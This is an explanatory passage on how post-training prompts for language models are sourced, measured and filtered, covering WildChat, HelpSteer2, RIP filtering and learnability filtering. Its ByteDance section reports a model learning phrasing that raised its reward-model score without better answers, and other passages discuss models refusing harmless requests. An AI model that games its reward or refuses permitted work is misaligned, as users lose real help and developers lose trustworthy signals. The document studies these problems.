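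Phrase searches also produce many false alarms. *Rufus-Air* initially flagged 11,874 examples for overlap with a software engineering test, but the overlap was only routine code for running tests, so the team kept them. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues compared their SFT text data with 595 benchmarks and removed about 180,000 of 6.1 million examples, or 2.9%. They removed 17% of one multilingual dataset, although almost none of those examples were contaminated. Removing flagged examples therefore discards some useful prompts, and in Apertus's case most of those were in languages other than English.

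However, translated test questions are a real problem. The search flagged 9,114 examples in PangeaInstruct, another multilingual dataset. The team read 100 of them and estimated that 71% of all the flagged examples were translations of benchmark questions.

### Old prompts and unclear licences

Public prompts get easier as models improve. *Rufus-Air* drops maths and science problems that its model already solves more than 80% of the time. A dataset that was difficult when it came out may therefore provide few useful prompts two years later, even though its listed size is unchanged.

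The answers may also have been in a model's training data. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of models that recommend things such as books and music, tested this with requests from Reddit. For 5.8% of requests, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, given only the request, named at least one item that Reddit users had suggested. A version with 9 billion parameters did so for 18.6%. Some of these matches may be good guesses rather than memorized answers, since popular titles come up often.

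Old answers become outdated in other ways. Xu and colleagues wanted to use a European dataset, but some of its responses contained the name of the model that had written them. A safety dataset contained refusals of harmless requests and a few harmful answers to dangerous ones. In both cases, the team had newer models write replacements.

A permissive licence on a combined dataset doesn't show that all the original writers and websites agreed to its terms, because a publisher can only license what it has the right to share. Of the 17 public datasets that *Rufus-Air* uses for SFT, 16 have permissive licences according to their own pages. One of these 16 includes chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M and problems from LeetCode, Codeforces and other competition sites. Another derives from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a sharing website. The remaining dataset forbids commercial use, even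 though the model that generated it has a permissive licence.

Forum posts raise the same issue. Reddit's terms don't allow researchers to redistribute the text of posts, so the planned data release for the recommendation study contains only ID numbers, which other researchers can use to fetch the text from an archive. Posts that users have deleted will be missing. This respects the users' choice, but two teams that download the dataset a year apart may train on different prompts.

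### The same datasets in many models

Some of *Rufus-Air*'s 17 datasets share sources. Two contain problems from versions of NuminaMath, a collection of exam and competition questions, and two others draw on the coding dataset OpenCodeReasoning. A developer who adds a second dataset for variety may be giving the first one's problems twice the weight. Removing duplicates within each dataset would not help, because the copies are in different datasets.

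Reuse also means that models from different organisations can be trained on the same prompts. WildChat supplied prompts for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, so people who used a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024 have influenced all three. If WildChat has few requests from nurses or farmers, each model gets little training on such requests, and a developer who compares the three may not notice the gap because they all share it. The Apertus team added its own data for languages such as Romansh and Swiss German, but only in SFT, not in the preference prompts.

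Sharing prompts makes research easier to interpret. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests how discussion of AI in a model's early training text affects its later behaviour. It used Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data for its own models. Because that data stayed the same across them, the researchers could attribute differences between the models to the earlier training.

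## Which source covers what people actually ask?

A developer's own logs cover its users' requests better than any other source, but only for those users and the months when it kept logs. A developer that borrows prompts from another product, or pays people to write them, needs a way to check how well they match real use. Researchers compare sets of prompts by the share of each type of request, how much the prompts differ from each other, and how many users and languages they include, but a set can do well on any of these measures and still cover real use badly.

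### Shares of request types

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort the reward model's prompts into ten use cases. Generation, such as writing a story about a bear at the beach, made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, together about 57%. Classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as one reason for the weak results of the FLAN and T0 models.

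Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has since published monthly figures based on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compares the first and last months of that data:

| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
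|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing (including editing, translation and summaries) | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Another one in five messages now looks for information, about as many as ask for writing, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

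InstructGPT's generation, rewriting and summarization prompts correspond roughly to "writing" in this table. Together they made up 56% of its prompts, while writing made up 21% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. Only about a fifth of those InstructGPT prompts asked the model to rewrite or summarize something, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that two thirds of ChatGPT's writing requests were about text the user had supplied. A reward model trained on InstructGPT's mix would therefore learn much more about judging new stories than about judging whether an edit kept the writer's meaning.

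Some of this change arises because OpenAI's early customers were mostly trying out a model for their own products, while ChatGPT's users are the general public. The products have also changed. Requests for images jumped when ChatGPT gained new image features in April 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell because programmers moved to coding tools and the API. If that is right, a developer that copied ChatGPT's current topic shares in its prompt set would give programming too little weight, because the programmers' requests are now in other logs.

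Each topic's share also depends on how the categories are defined. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 US adults into 28 subjects, and the largest was health, at about one conversation in ten. OpenAI's seven broad topics don't show this, because health advice falls under practical guidance and a factual question about a disease could count as seeking information. The shares also change with the time of year. The same panel's questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, so a log collected in December would contain too few of them.

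Classification is also imprecise. Chatterji and colleagues classified 36% of messages in July 2024 as writing, compared with 34.1% in OpenAI's newer release, which used the same classifier instructions on a different sample. A difference of two or three percentage points between two sets of prompts may therefore mean very little.

A developer can easily correct an unbalanced mix of prompts by resampling, but resampling can't add a type of request that the log doesn't contain. In the sample of WildChat that its creators classified, 61.9% of conversations were about writing. To match ChatGPT's 21.4%, a developer could keep about one in six of the writing prompts and all of the others, which would leave nearly half of the log. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different classifiers.

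### Distance between prompts

Categories are too coarse to distinguish a log with a thousand different writing tasks from one with the same task a thousand times. Embeddings offer a finer measure. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two arrows is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For $n$ prompts with arrows $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the average over all pairs is

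$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

Jin and colleagues calculated this for 500 examples from each of three preference datasets, or 124,750 pairs per dataset. Their RLHI data, built from WildChat, scored 0.865, HelpSteer2 scored 0.848 and Anthropic's HH-RLHF scored 0.751. They concluded that real conversations are more diverse than existing datasets made with paid annotators.

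However, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 95% of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users chose to share their conversations. The annotators only rated the answers. The comparison is therefore between two datasets of mostly user-written prompts, which scored almost the same, and one written by crowdworkers, which scored much lower. This makes a better case for users' prompts than the original interpretation did, although three datasets are not many.

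Curation also affected the scores. Wang and colleagues grouped similar prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, which would have made HelpSteer2 more varied than ShareGPT itself. Jin and colleagues removed the Midjourney instructions from WildChat. If a share $f$ of a dataset consists of near-identical prompts and all other pairs are a distance $d$ apart, the average distance is about $d(1 - f^2)$. If 28% of the WildChat data had been Midjourney instructions, its score would have been about 0.80 instead of 0.865, a difference four times the gap between WildChat and HelpSteer2.

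The measure is also poor at detecting rare subjects. If a dataset has $k$ equally common topics, with near-identical prompts within each topic, the average distance is about $d(1 - 1/k)$, where $d$ is the average distance between prompts on different topics. The score reaches 90% of its maximum with 10 topics, 99% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. Going from 100 topics to 1,000 would therefore raise the score by less than 1%, even though the dataset would cover ten times as many topics.

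The average distance between prompts measures how much they differ from each other, not how well they match what users ask. A developer could raise it by adding Latin riddles and chess positions, even if users never ask about either. Customers of an airline's booking assistant ask about a narrow range of things, so a training set that covered their questions perfectly would score badly.

To measure relevance, a developer could sample recent user requests and find the closest training prompt to each. Requests with no close match would show what the training prompts don't cover. But this requires a log from the product in question, and a developer with no users yet would have to use another product's log.

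### Counting users and languages

With more users, a few people's habits are less likely to dominate the prompts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts came from about 5,200 customers, judging by an average of 6.01 prompts each, while WildChat's came from more than 200,000 IP addresses. Many people probably shared some of those addresses, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* discarded any linked to more than three countries, states or languages. A count of users also gives the same weight to someone who sent one message as to someone who sent thousands.

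Language counts can be even more misleading. Zhao and colleagues identified 68 languages in WildChat, counting only those that appeared in more than 100 prompts. But *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that more than half of the 15,000 interactions labelled as German began with the same request for ten keywords. Some of the interactions labelled as Japanese contained Chinese text.

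The measured share of non-English text also depends on whether a study counts turns or whole conversations. Zhao and colleagues report that 7.65% of the turns in ShareGPT were not in English. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) counted conversations and found that just over 70% were in English, which leaves nearly 30% in other languages. The two studies may also have used different versions of the data and different language detectors, so a developer can't easily tell which figure to expect.

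For InstructGPT, software classified about 96% of 110,000 prompts as English, but Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or more. They list 36 other languages, from Spanish to Tibetan. If the higher estimate is right, those languages shared at most 1,100 prompts, or about 30 each on average, which is too few to cover what speakers of a language such as Spanish ask.

### Requests that hardly anyone makes

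Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from somebody on dialysis who wants to know how to fast safely during Ramadan. If requests of some kind make up a share $p$ of use, and a developer draws $n$ logged prompts at random, the probability that none of them is of that kind is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 31{,}144$, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the chance of getting no such prompts is about 4%. The developer can expect about three, which is too few to cover different medicines, stages of illness and ways of fasting.

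Users also make many kinds of rare request. If 1,000 of these kinds each made up 0.01% of use, together they would make up 10%, and a sample of this size would miss about 44 of them.

The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent draw, but one person's prompts tend to be alike. If each of the 5,200 customers sent six prompts of a single kind, the sample would contain only about 5,200 independent draws, and the chance of missing a request with a share of 0.0001 would rise from 4% to about 60%. The sample would still contain three such prompts on average, but it would usually have either none or six from one customer. Real customers vary what they ask, so the true probability is somewhere between 4% and 60%.

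Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for this. If each person contributes $m$ prompts, then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating an average. Here $\rho$ measures how alike one person's prompts are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than prompts from different people and 1 if they are all the same.

A developer that wants 200 prompts about fasting on dialysis would have to collect about two million logged prompts to expect that many, or it could order 200 from kidney specialists. The formula also applies to the specialists' prompts. With a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, 200 prompts from four doctors are worth about 34 independent ones, and 200 from 20 doctors are worth about 105, so spreading the order over more writers is a cheap way to get more from it.

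Adding these 200 prompts to InstructGPT's 31,144 would give the subject 0.6% of the mix, about 64 times its share of use. That extra weight may be sensible if a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. The doctors' prompts would still differ from patients' questions, since a doctor knows which details matter and a patient may leave them out. The doctors could use the few real examples in a log to see what patients' messages look like.

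Very large products don't have this shortage. People sent about 2.6 billion messages a day to ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, so a type of request that makes up 0.01% of messages would appear about 260,000 times a day. These requests are hard to find, though, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would produce about 26 million false alarms a day, or about 100 for every real example.

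### Who is missing?

If the people with a particular need don't use the product, $p$ is zero in its logs and a larger sample will not help. Logs also underrepresent people who use AI only occasionally. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, by Edelman, reports polling in which 19% of US adults used AI on at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8% in March. These people presumably send far more messages than others, so a log mainly reflects what they ask.

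The mix of users also changes over time. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users whose first names could be classified had typically masculine ones. By September 2026, users with typically feminine names sent 51.8% of messages. Rijo also notes that the share from people aged 65 and over tripled in just over two years, but only to 2.7%. A developer that trains on logs from 2023 gets prompts from a time when ChatGPT's users were a much narrower group. Contractors could write prompts on behalf of people who don't use chatbots, but they would be guessing what those people want.

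Logs from a global product can contain many languages. Speakers of languages other than English are now the majority of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Nordqvist's *What Google's new AI study tells us* (2026) reports that a sample of 15 million conversations with Google's AI products covered 140 languages.

Developers often discard this variety later. Wang and colleagues removed every non-English prompt from HelpSteer2 because their annotators, all based in the US, were not expected to know other languages. They also removed prompts with code in popular programming languages because the annotators had no coding expertise. Jin and colleagues kept only English prompts from WildChat. Uzbek is one of the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT, but a developer with plenty of Uzbek logs would still need a person or model that can tell a good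 Uzbek answer from a bad one.

Business requests are scarce in most public data. OpenAI's usage figures exclude enterprise plans and Codex, its coding agent, and *Signals individual data* (2026), also from OpenAI, acknowledges that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Prompts written by volunteers don't fill this gap, since *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, found that OpenAssistant's volunteers had supplied few prompts for rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction and questions about a given text. Many of these tasks need a long document, which may have deterred volunteers.

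NVIDIA made both HelpSteer datasets. It collected 10,459 prompts for the first one, many for those neglected tasks. These prompts average about 2,490 characters, compared with 713 for the mostly user-written prompts in HelpSteer2. A developer that relies on shared chats therefore misses long source material as well as business subjects. Wang and colleagues added a small number of NVIDIA's own prompts to HelpSteer2 to compensate.

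Dangerous requests are probably underrepresented in logs and usage studies. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to opt out of training or use a temporary chat. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out, along with deleted conversations and banned accounts, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such requests are. Red-teaming only partly makes up for this, because most crowdworkers know too little microbiology to imitate a trained person who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer can hire microbiologists to write those prompts, but they would still have to guess how such a person would disguise the request.

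## How are bad prompts found and removed?

A prompt on an important subject can still be useless for training. It may be unclear, like the WildChat message that read only "alignment in excel vb.net", or incomplete, like the hundreds of WildChat messages that consist of a scene from a script with no request. It may be unanswerable because it contradicts itself or refers to a document that the user forgot to paste in. Even a clear and sensible prompt is bad for training if all of the model's answers earn the same score, which contractors' "stumpers" are meant to avoid. Whether this happens depends on the model, because a large model may always solve a puzzle that a small one solves only sometimes.

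Removing duplicates and personal details does not remove most bad prompts. A developer could ask a strong language model to rate each prompt, but the answers to a prompt may be better evidence of its quality than its wording.

### Judging a prompt by its answers

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, proposed a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). Most of the team worked at Meta, and Jin and colleagues later used the same filter in RLHI. It works as follows:

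1. The model that the developer wants to train writes 64 answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores all 64.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The developer keeps the prompt only if the rejected answer scores well, the rejected answer is long, and the gap between the two scores is small.

In symbols, with $y_c$ and $y_r$ again for the chosen and rejected answers, a prompt $x$ must satisfy

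$$r(x,y_r)\ge\tau_1,\qquad \mathrm{length}(y_r)\ge\tau_2,\qquad r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\le\tau_3$$

Yu and colleagues tried several values for each cut-off $\tau$ and got the best results by setting all three at the median.

The score test assumes that bad prompts produce bad answers. It is strict because it looks at the worst of 64 answers. If 5% of the model's answers to a prompt are poor, the chance that at least one of the 64 is poor is about 96%, so a prompt passes only if the model handles it well nearly every time. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found some support for the assumption in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They had a language model rate the prompts in five public preference datasets, and in most of the datasets, the chosen answers to higher-rated prompts earned higher scores.

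The length test has a weaker justification. Several earlier studies had found that models trained on longer answers, including longer rejected ones, tended to do better. A very short answer can also be a sign that the model refused or couldn't handle the prompt.

The gap test is meant to find ambiguous prompts. If someone pastes in a page of code and asks nothing, the model may explain it, tidy it, extend it or look for bugs. These answers reflect different interpretations of the prompt, and the reward model will score some interpretations much higher than others.

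### What filtering did to WildChat

Yu and colleagues applied RIP to 20,000 English opening messages from WildChat. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the 4,538 that passed and compared it with models trained on other selections. They used three tests, all of which use language models to judge the answers. One of them, Arena-Hard, consists of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
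|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 0 | 20.9% | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| No filter, but a less extreme rejected answer | 20,000 | 48.2% | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Prompts that a language model rated as useful | 15,963 | 47.4% | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Prompts whose two answers share many words | 9,904 | 49.0% | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP without the gap test | 6,762 | 57.1% | 42.3 | 45.5 |
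| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP kept less than a quarter of the prompts and beat the unfiltered set on every test. Its lead over the other filters is clear only on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it scored half a point more than the filter based on shared words, well within the margin of error. On WildBench, it scored 0.4 more than the filter that used a model to rate prompts.

The method also worked for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Training on 17,725 of 40,000 prompts raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 54.3% to 67.7% and its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. Filtering with answers from the 8B model instead gave the 70B model scores of 64.5% and 76.7, so a developer can get much of the benefit by filtering with a smaller model.

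The three tests overlap, so many prompts that fail one also fail another. Together they kept 22.7% of the prompts, while three independent cuts at the median would have kept 12.5%. The gap test adds the least. It kept two thirds of the prompts that passed the score and length tests, and adding it improved each of the three results by less than a point.

To check what the RIP filter had removed, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B to rate 10,000 WildChat prompts from 1 (pretty useful) to 5 (harmful to training). Both models gave a 4 or a 5 to 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts and 8.9% of those that passed RIP. Prompt quality may vary a good deal between logs. On a different scale, Djuhera and colleagues' model rated 35% of the prompts in HelpSteer2, which came mostly from ShareGPT, as average or worse.

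RIP also removes a lot of good prompts. If the two rates hold for the whole set of 20,000, the filter caught about 91% of the low-quality prompts but discarded about 73% of the others. A developer with a large log can accept this loss. Yu and colleagues could draw on about 190,000 WildChat prompts, and when they increased the filtered set to 20,000, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 57.8% to 58.5%. A developer who had paid doctors to write 200 prompts would not want to lose most of them.

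Some of the good prompts disappear for a bad reason. One group of 646 messages asked for a reply to post in a discussion and insisted that it be "very short, concise & clear". The request could hardly be plainer, but a good answer to it is short, so it tends to fail the length test. (A developer would want to remove most of these near-copies anyway.)

Reward model scores for answers also vary by topic, so a single cut-off for the whole log removes more prompts from some topics than from others. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) noticed this when they returned to the method in *CoT-Self-Instruct*. A developer can avoid much of this imbalance by ranking prompts within each topic and keeping the best of each.

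### Where did the refusals go?

RIP reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 12.27% to 0.00%. Yu and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B refused it on safety grounds in any of three answers each. This measures how often cautious models refuse, so the unsafe share probably includes some harmless requests. The filter removed most of a group of 466 prompts, mainly requests for comic stories about fictional characters, which Llama 3.1 8B was reluctant to write.

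The filter removes prompts that draw refusals because refusals are short and the reward model gives them low scores. One refusal among 64 answers can be enough to remove a prompt. The model then gets no training in refusing dangerous requests or in answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

With this reward model, removing the dangerous requests may still be safer than keeping them, because its scores were not designed around safety. If it ranks a refusal last, DPO trains the model being trained away from refusing. But a developer who filters a log this way needs other prompts, and a judge that rewards good refusals, to teach the model when to refuse. Yu and colleagues didn't test their models' safety and recommend that future work do so.

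### Does the gain hold up?

Filtering WildChat prompts with RIP barely changed the length of the trained model's answers. They were about 4% shorter than the unfiltered model's on AlpacaEval, which also corrects for length, and about 3% longer on Arena-Hard. RIP selects for long rejected answers and model judges often favour length, so a wordier model could have inflated the scores.

Filtering also helped on HelpSteer2, where people had rated two existing answers to each prompt. Keeping half of its roughly 10,000 prompts raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%, the Arena-Hard score from 26.8 to 35.0 and the WildBench score from 37.1 to 39.5. The best version used only the length test, so it needed people's ratings only to decide which answer was rejected. This time the model's AlpacaEval answers were 12% longer after filtering. Length doesn't explain most of the gain, though, because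 a model trained on prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had rated highly wrote answers of the same length and won only 27.8% of comparisons.

The choice of judge matters more. *CoT-Self-Instruct* comes from much the same team and repeats the WildChat experiment with another reward model and 5,000 preference pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, filtering raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.1% to 57.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 52.7 to 59.1. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 43.0% to 44.5%, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 42.6 to 41.7. Part of the original improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and it is unclear which judge's ratings better match users' preferences.

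Djuhera and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and IBM found that applying a RIP-style filter to HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, slightly lowered benchmark scores, by 1.08 points for a Llama model and 0.67 for a Qwen model. Their benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, whereas RIP was originally tested on open-ended requests. Discarding prompts with short answers could plausibly improve a model's essays without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions.

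They also had trouble with their own filter, which removed too many factual questions and reasoning tasks. It kept only prompts that a language model had rated "good" or "excellent" and whose chosen answer an independent reward model also preferred. After adding more maths and coding examples, they put back 3,000 questions and reasoning tasks whose wording the language model had rated only "average" but whose answers scored well. That raised the average score from 55.4 to 56.0 for Llama and from 61.6 to 62.1 for Qwen, so a prompt with only average wording can still be useful.

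RIP may also work partly by removing bad answers. In one run in the table above, Yu and colleagues kept all 20,000 prompts but replaced each prompt's lowest-scoring answer with one a quarter of the way up the ranking. This gave 2.8 of RIP's 5.2-point gain on Arena-Hard and 3.0 of its 4.1-point gain on WildBench, but no gain on AlpacaEval.

This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which argues, mostly from theory, that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected answers may not always be critical. But a rejected answer can be useful evidence about the prompt even if it matters little as a training example. The best of 64 answers can look fine even when the prompt is poor, and when Yu and colleagues filtered on the chosen answer's score instead, the improvement on their validation set was only about a fifth as large.

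### Keeping the prompts that score worst

ByteDance researchers Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did almost the opposite of RIP in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added five million new prompts to an existing million and found that the model did not improve. Their reward model scored the model's answer above a reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references. The model had learned phrasing that raised its score without improving the answer, and this was more common among higher-scoring answers.

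They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. This, together with training on coding and maths first, improved the overall result on one of their test sets by 1.1 points.

Both approaches can make sense, because a low score has more than one cause. In a raw log, it often means that nobody could tell what the user wanted. A developer who kept the lowest-scoring tenth of WildChat would probably end up with a lot of script fragments. Shen and colleagues' new prompts came mainly from public collections of maths, coding, writing and instruction-following tasks, which probably contain fewer fragments, so a low score was more likely to mean the task was hard. The training methods also differed. A long reinforcement learning run gives a model many chances to exploit the reward model, while the DPO runs used a fixed set of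 answers.

### Writing new prompts from the good ones

A filtered log can also supply examples for synthetic prompts. In Yu and colleagues' Self-RIP method, Llama 3.1 8B is given eight prompts that passed the filter and generates more in the same style. The team collected 20,000 of these, removed any that closely resembled an earlier one, and could then apply the score and length tests again.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
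|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered WildChat | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Synthetic, from filtered examples | 20,000 | 53.6% | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Synthetic, from filtered examples, then filtered again | 18,812 | 60.2% | 42.1 | 42.5 |

The twice-filtered synthetic prompts did best on AlpacaEval but worse than the real ones on WildBench, where prompts from WildChat had an advantage. It is harder to explain why the second filter improved one result and lowered the other two. The filter may have made the prompts more uniform.

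The quality of the examples mattered. A model trained on synthetic prompts based on unfiltered WildChat messages scored 49.1% on AlpacaEval, about the same as one trained on the unfiltered messages themselves. But the developer doesn't need many good examples. With only 256 filtered prompts to imitate, the twice-filtered version reached 58.9%.

Even when Llama imitated unfiltered messages, 81% of its prompts passed the score and length tests, compared with 34% of the real messages. Model-written prompts rarely leave out the question. A model also seems to write mostly prompts that it can already answer well, which is a drawback if the developer wants to find its weaknesses.

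*CoT-Self-Instruct* improves the writing step. The model receives two filtered prompts on similar subjects, lists what they have in common, plans a new prompt and then writes it. Averaged over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with both judges, models trained on these prompts scored 53.9 without further filtering, compared with 46.8 for unfiltered WildChat. Filtering with RIP raised the WildChat score by 3.9 points, to 50.7, and the synthetic score by only 0.8, probably because the synthetic prompts had less noise to remove.

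The log is still necessary despite these results, since real users wrote the examples. None of the three tests would show whether the synthetic prompts still include the rare requests in the log, and a model that looks for what two prompts have in common seems unlikely to preserve them.

### Neither too easy nor too hard

When a prompt has a known correct answer, a developer can directly measure whether the model can learn anything from it. This is called learnability filtering. *Rufus-Air* applies a particularly strict version to questions that require searching the web.

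The team began with 36,614 questions. It first removed any question that the model answered correctly without searching in at least one of eight attempts, because training on these might reward the model for relying on memory. The model then tried each remaining question eight times with its search tools. It never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. The team kept only the questions that the model solved one, two or three times, which left about 2,200.

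The reason for dropping both extremes lies in how the training algorithm uses rewards. It generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The algorithm makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a group of eight with two right answers has an average of 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though it made up to 100 searches and other tool calls on each attempt.

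Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the model solves a question one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail and the team discards it. But training uses groups of 16 attempts, which would give the same question an 81% chance of at least one right answer. Some of the "never solved" questions were therefore probably useful, while others may have had wrong reference answers. More attempts would help separate the two, but they are expensive when each one involves dozens of searches.

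*Rufus-Air* treats failures differently in other stages. For coding, it keeps problems that the model failed in all four trial attempts, since the model may solve them later. It drops those that a stronger model never solved, because they may be broken. For maths, science and logic puzzles, it repeats the difficulty check throughout training, so problems once too hard can come back into use as the model improves.

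Learnability filtering keeps prompts whose answers differ in score, while RIP keeps prompts whose best and worst answers score about the same. The two methods are compatible because a score gap means different things for different kinds of prompts. The search questions had reference answers, and a language model checked each attempt against them, so a gap usually meant that one attempt was right and another wrong. With an open-ended prompt, a gap may only mean that two answers interpreted the request differently. An open-ended prompt, such as a request for a birthday poem, also has no correct answer, so a filter can't count how many of eight attempts solved it. In its RLHF stage, *Rufus-Air* removed only examples whose original answers were missing or degenerate.

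## How does the choice of prompts change the tuned model?

Comparing prompts from different sources is harder than filtering a single log, because a dataset usually comes with its own answers and preference labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of preference training, applied DPO to the same model with each of 14 datasets. The average score on 11 benchmarks ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, but the datasets differed in their answers and judges as well as their prompts. Djuhera and colleagues also used one training procedure for every dataset, and the smaller mixture they selected, UltraMix, beat larger individual datasets. They selected it partly by how well its answers scored, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompts alone. OpenAI's comparison of its own data with FLAN and T0 also didn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

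Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test of how prompts affect the tuned model. The model generates its own answers and the reward model scores them, so researchers can change the prompts and keep everything else the same.

### Changing only the prompts

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared three sets of prompts while training Llama 3.1 8B to reason at length before answering everyday requests. After SFT on about 6,000 examples, they applied reinforcement learning with the same reward model and each set of prompts: about 7,500 conversational requests from WildChat, prompts from UltraFeedback, and a random sample of Tülu 3's SFT prompts.

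| Prompts | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT only) | −1.6 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 61.1 |
| WildChat | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 35.5 | 47.3 | 13.8 | 50.7 |
| Random Tülu 3 | 22.2 | 42.7 | 11.5 | 59.5 |

All three sets improved the chat scores, and WildChat improved them most. Its lead over UltraFeedback is larger on AlpacaEval (5.0 points) than on WildBench (2.6), which consists of WildChat requests, so familiarity with the test can't fully explain the result. Bhaskar and colleagues think that UltraFeedback's prompts were too simple and that the Tülu 3 sample contained too many maths problems and jailbreaks.

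The prompts may not have caused the ten-point fall in general knowledge with UltraFeedback. When the team kept the WildChat prompts and switched to a newer version of the reward model, the chat scores rose and general knowledge fell even further, to 47.7.

The choice of reward model affected chat scores more than the choice of prompts did. Replacing WildChat prompts with the Tülu 3 sample lowered the average of the three chat scores from 35.4 to 25.5. Keeping the WildChat prompts but using ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, lowered it to 14.8.

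*AIR* (2025) isolates the effect of prompt choice in DPO. The researchers took prompts from ShareGPT and UltraFeedback, collected five answers to each from different models, and had a language model score every answer from 0 to 9. They sorted the prompts by the variance of their scores. Scores of 7, 7, 8, 6 and 7 have a variance of 0.4, while scores of 9, 8, 3, 7 and 8 have a variance of 4.4. With the number of training pairs held equal, prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results. They also outperformed prompts that two language models rated as top quality, by an average of 2.2 points. This agrees with the gap test in the RIP filter.

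The researchers then combined this selection with better ways of scoring and pairing the answers. Together, the changes raised the average benchmark score from 40.4 with ordinary preference data to 45.7. Choosing the prompts contributed 1.1 of those 5.3 points, and a simpler scoring method contributed 1.8. Prompt selection was added last and might have contributed more if the answers had still been poor.

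Changing the mix of subjects can also make the tuned model worse. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers replaced about 40% of a set of UltraFeedback prompts with maths and coding prompts to try to improve those skills. On Tülu 2, the overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models, while maths and coding scores rose in some runs and fell in others. The researchers suggest that UltraFeedback was already varied enough. On a model built from Llama 3, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. A prompt mix that suits one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

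### Prompts that the reward model can't score

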